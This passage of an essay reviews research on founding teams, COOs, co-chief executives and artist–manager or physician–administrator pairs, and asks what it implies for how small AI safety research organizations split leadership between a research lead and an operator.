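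Each additional kind of work raised the chance of success by 8.9 percentage points. But for companies that competed through innovation, the gain was 8.4 points smaller, so it almost disappeared. The researchers rated a company as more innovative if its founders considered innovation critical, if it held a patent, and if its idea had come from a research laboratory. In these companies, all-technical founding teams did slightly better than others, by 3.7 points.

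The results also varied by industry. All-technical teams had a 12.8-point advantage in fields such as biotechnology, where young companies usually rely on larger partners for sales and regulatory approval. In fields such as software, where young companies have to build those functions themselves, each additional kind of work among the founders added 7.9 points.

An AI safety research group resembles the innovative companies more than the others. If a fiscal sponsor handles its payroll and visas, that sponsor is somewhat like a biotechnology company's larger partner. By that reasoning, an operator co-founder would add least to a small, sponsored research group and more to an organization that runs its own office and training programmes. The analogy is loose, since a sponsor doesn't sell anything for the group, and a profitable sale is a poor measure of success for a nonprofit.

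Eesley and colleagues got similar results for first-time founders under 28 and for teams who had met through family, friends, school or a laboratory. These founders probably hadn't chosen one another to suit a strategy, so planning is less likely to explain the pattern. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the team or the strategy came first. They also left open whether early employees and advisers could supply the missing skills just as well, which a researcher choosing between a co-founder and an early COO would most want to know. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their warning that founders can't expect to fix the team later by hiring managers.

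*Entrepreneurial Team Composition Characteristics and New Venture Performance*, a meta-analysis of 55 samples with 8,892 observations, also found that a team's make-up was related to how well the company did. But comparing teams with one another doesn't show whether a founder needed a team.

### Companies with a COO

The most discouraging result for operators comes from large companies. Donald Hambrick and Albert Cannella, in *CEOs who have COOs* (2004), found that chief executives with COOs delivered substantially worse performance than those without. The study covered more than 400 companies in 21 industries from 1987 to 1996, according to TIME's *Memo to the COO*. Hambrick and Cannella had expected COOs to help more in some circumstances, such as in fast-changing industries or under chief executives with little operational experience, but found almost no evidence of this.

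Chief executives in the study who lacked experience in operations, or in running that particular company, were more likely to have a COO. This makes the main result hard to interpret. Splitting the job may slow companies down, or boards may appoint COOs where the chief executive is already struggling.

An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose 50 healthy companies would each earn $10 million a year without a COO, and 50 struggling ones would each earn $4 million. A COO adds $1 million at any company, but 40 of the struggling companies hire one and only 10 of the healthy ones do. The companies with COOs then earn $6.2 million on average, which is $2.6 million less than the $8.8 million average for those without, even though every COO raised earnings. Comparing companies of similar health would reveal the benefit, but a board may hire a COO because of worries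 that don't appear in any accounts.

A later study, *Why top management team characteristics matter when employing a chief operating officer* (Marcel, 2009), found the opposite. Among 153 firms in five industries, those with COOs did better on two standard measures, including return on assets. In a sample of 207 chief executives, *The presence of a separate COO/president and its impact on strategic change* (Zhang, 2006) found that companies doing badly tended to change strategy more if they had a separate COO or president. That could help a research organization with a failing agenda, though a large change of strategy isn't necessarily a good one.

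In AI safety, the bias could also be in the opposite direction. If organizations add a COO because they are already growing, as the Center for AI Safety seems to have done, comparing organizations with and without COOs will make COOs look more useful than they are.

Companies also appoint COOs for different reasons, so an average across all of them may not mean much. Bennett and Miles interviewed dozens of COOs and chief executives for *Second in Command* (2006) and identified seven reasons. A COO may be there to carry out the strategy, lead a particular change, mentor an inexperienced chief executive, supply skills the chief executive lacks, share the job as a partner, or prepare to take over. Some companies give the title to an executive they are afraid of losing. Most operators in AI safety seem to carry out plans and supply missing skills, although Malo Bourgon at MIRI eventually took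 over.

The people Bennett and Miles interviewed all wanted the two leaders to settle at the start who decides what. This was easier when their skills differed. Where the skills overlapped, the chief executive was more likely to interfere, or the COO to suspect it. A researcher paired with an operator should therefore have less trouble with boundaries than two generalists would. But the article is based on interviews and doesn't compare how the companies performed. One of its authors also worked in executive recruitment.

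### Two chief executives

LawZero's two presidents are more like co-chief executives, who share the top title at a company. Krause, Priem and Love studied 71 such pairs at American public companies between 2000 and 2010 in *Who's in charge here?* They estimated each person's power from salary, years at the company, share ownership and whether they chaired the board. They then compared the gap in power between the two with the company's later return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' stake).

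strategy+business' *Who's the Boss?* gives the results. Companies whose leaders had equal power had slightly negative returns. The estimated return rose as the gap widened, to a peak of about 243 percent over ten years, and then fell to 209 percent and lower as one leader became dominant. With only 71 pairs, the general shape is more believable than the exact figures.

The study compares pairs with other pairs, so it can't show whether any of these companies would have done better with one chief executive. It also doesn't prove that unequal power caused the higher returns, because a talented founder with a large shareholding could be responsible for both.

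*When Does Co-Leadership Drive Innovation?* (Matozza and D'Amico, 2020) examined research and development spending at American companies between 2000 and 2016 and found the same rise and fall. This only partially confirms the earlier result, because the two studies cover overlapping periods and probably share many companies. Research spending also doesn't measure how well the research was done.

Other studies are more favourable to co-chief executives. In *A Reconsideration of Corporate Monarchy*, Hübner and Gausling, who themselves favour shared leadership, review work by Dennis and colleagues, Arena and colleagues, and Hasija and colleagues, as well as the study of power gaps.

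| Study | Companies with co-chief executives | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, 2009 | 68, from 1993 to 2005 | Share prices rose slightly when a company announced a co-chief executive |
| Arena and colleagues, 2011 | 111, from 1998 to 2008 | Higher market value relative to book value; pairs lasted about 4.5 years, much like single chief executives |
| Hasija and colleagues, 2017 | 55, from 1996 to 2014, with 55 comparison companies | Better ratings for social responsibility |

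Arena and colleagues also found that companies with two chief executives tended to have fewer independent directors. They suggested that the two leaders might watch each other, doing part of the board's job. Redwood Research's two leaders did little to check its growth in this way.

None of the studies in this review covered small businesses or nonprofits. In a nonprofit, where the two leaders own no shares and may earn nearly the same, much of the difference in power comes from board seats, titles, and which leader the funders and researchers would follow. Only one of LawZero's two presidents, Yoshua Bengio, sits on its board, so they may be more like the unequal pairs that did well than their shared title suggests.

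Recent writing on shared leadership offers more advice than data. In *When Two Leaders Are Better Than One*, Watkins (2025) uses examples such as Oracle and Netflix to argue that co-CEOs can make better decisions if their roles are clear. Watkins also warns that outsiders may not know which of the two to deal with.

### Artists, doctors and managers

The arts and health care provide the closest comparison, because they often pair a specialist with a manager. Bhansing describes subsidized performing arts organizations as commonly led by an artistic executive and a business executive of equal rank. Like many AI safety groups, these organizations depend on money from people who don't use what they produce. But theatres have run this way for long enough that a new managing director usually knows what the job involves.

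Even so, Reid and Fjellvær (2024), in *Introducing and summarizing the book*, call research on these pairs "limited and dispersed". Researchers disagree about whether the two leaders are bound to clash. Reynolds, Tonks and MacNeill (2017), in *Collaborative Leadership in the Arts as a Unique Form of Dual Leadership*, studied artistic directors and general managers in Australian companies and found that some were better described as collaborators. A few good partnerships show that conflict isn't inevitable, but not how common it is.

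In hospitals, an easy relationship between co-leaders can hide a different problem. *Bridging Competing Demands through Co-leadership?* (Gibeau, Langley and colleagues, 2020) followed 20 pairs in four health care organizations in Quebec for two years. In each pair, a physician and an administrator ran a clinical programme together. Most of the administrators had previously run their programmes alone. The new arrangement was meant to give physicians more say and to get their help with the organization's goals.

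Most pairs found a way to work together but were less successful at balancing medical and managerial concerns. Often one side had largely absorbed the other. The researchers concluded that a pair that works together smoothly may not be doing what it was set up to do.

The same thing could happen in an AI safety organization. An operator who gradually accepts the research lead's view of every expense will get along well with the lead but will stop giving useful warnings about the runway. A research lead could also start proposing only projects that are easy to budget and report on. In both cases the organization would lose the benefit of a second point of view.

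Gibeau and colleagues draw on their earlier work, which described four ways for a pair to share a role. The leaders can divide it with enough overlap to stay in touch, or one can do most of it. They can also duplicate each other's work, as when a research lead and an operator both approach the same funders. Or they can lose contact, and the research lead might promise a new employee a start date before the operator has checked the visa.

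One person could instead do both jobs, but the hospital research that Gibeau and colleagues review suggests this has its own difficulties. Some doctors who became managers still cared mainly about professional goals, while nurses who became managers struggled to get either side to accept their authority. Similarly, an operator who studies AI safety may understand the research better without gaining much influence over the researchers.

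The Quebec study is the nearest match to a research lead and an operator, but it examined how the pairs worked together and doesn't show whether patients or budgets did better as a result. The pairs also had senior managers above them who could step in, whereas the leaders of a small nonprofit have only a part-time board. *Evaluating the clinical dyad leadership model* (2020), a review that began with 307 articles on such pairs in health care, found that much was still unknown about their benefits and drawbacks.

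### How conflict reaches the staff

When two leaders disagree, the people just below them have to decide whom to obey. Inside the Arts' *Shared Leadership Provides Opportunity To Manage Up* (2017) discusses a study of employees in this position, who can be torn between artistic and financial demands and unsure where their loyalty lies. In an AI safety group, a research lead might tell a project manager to extend an experiment after the operator has said the computing budget is spent. The manager can defy one of them, stall, or ask whichever leader is more likely to give the desired answer. If choosing whom to ask works, other employees will learn to do it too, and each leader will hear only part of what is going on.

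The leaders may also start to distrust each other. *Why having co-CEOs is a bad idea* (Vozza, 2017) reports on research that found leaders often become paranoid when they have to share the spotlight. Corning's chief executive told Bennett and Miles that some employees always try to divide the top two leaders, so the trust between them has to be absolute.

Several executives in Bennett and Miles's article had ways to contain the problem. At Sun Microsystems, employees who reported to the COO, Ed Zander, could complain to the chief executive, Scott McNealy, who listened but then sent them back to Zander and supported Zander's decisions. At Quest Diagnostics, the chief executive and the second-in-command spoke by phone at four o'clock almost every Sunday for five years, so they had a regular time to disagree in private.

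Ebbers and Wijnberg's *Can Two Heads Lead?* describes how a film's first assistant director, who works below both the director and the producer, sometimes helps manage conflicts between art and commerce. A chief of staff or research manager might do the same in a larger AI safety organization, if both leaders trusted that person.

A group of five has no such layer. Everyone probably works with both leaders every day and will notice an argument almost immediately, so private conversations matter more and formal reporting lines matter less. It is unclear how well these methods work, since executives whose partnerships failed may have tried them too.

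### Without a sales figure

When its leaders disagree, an AI safety research group has no outside test comparable to those available to companies and theatres. Two executives who disagree about a product can put it on sale and see who was right. The result may be slow or ambiguous, but neither executive controls it. A theatre depends partly on subsidies, but it can still count its audience.

This makes equal authority riskier than in a company, because an argument over the agenda can go on for years without a result both leaders accept. It also makes a second opinion on the research lead's choices more valuable. The research on power gaps fits both concerns. A pair with a clear senior member can reach a decision, but if that person becomes too dominant, the other may stop objecting or leave.

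Survival may also be a less reliable measure of success for research organizations. Greenberg and Mollick counted a venture as a success if it was still operating, which is reasonable for a small business. But a research group that discovers its agenda is hopeless may do more good by closing and letting its staff work elsewhere. If a second leader makes it easier to admit that, pairs could close more often and still be better at running research organizations.
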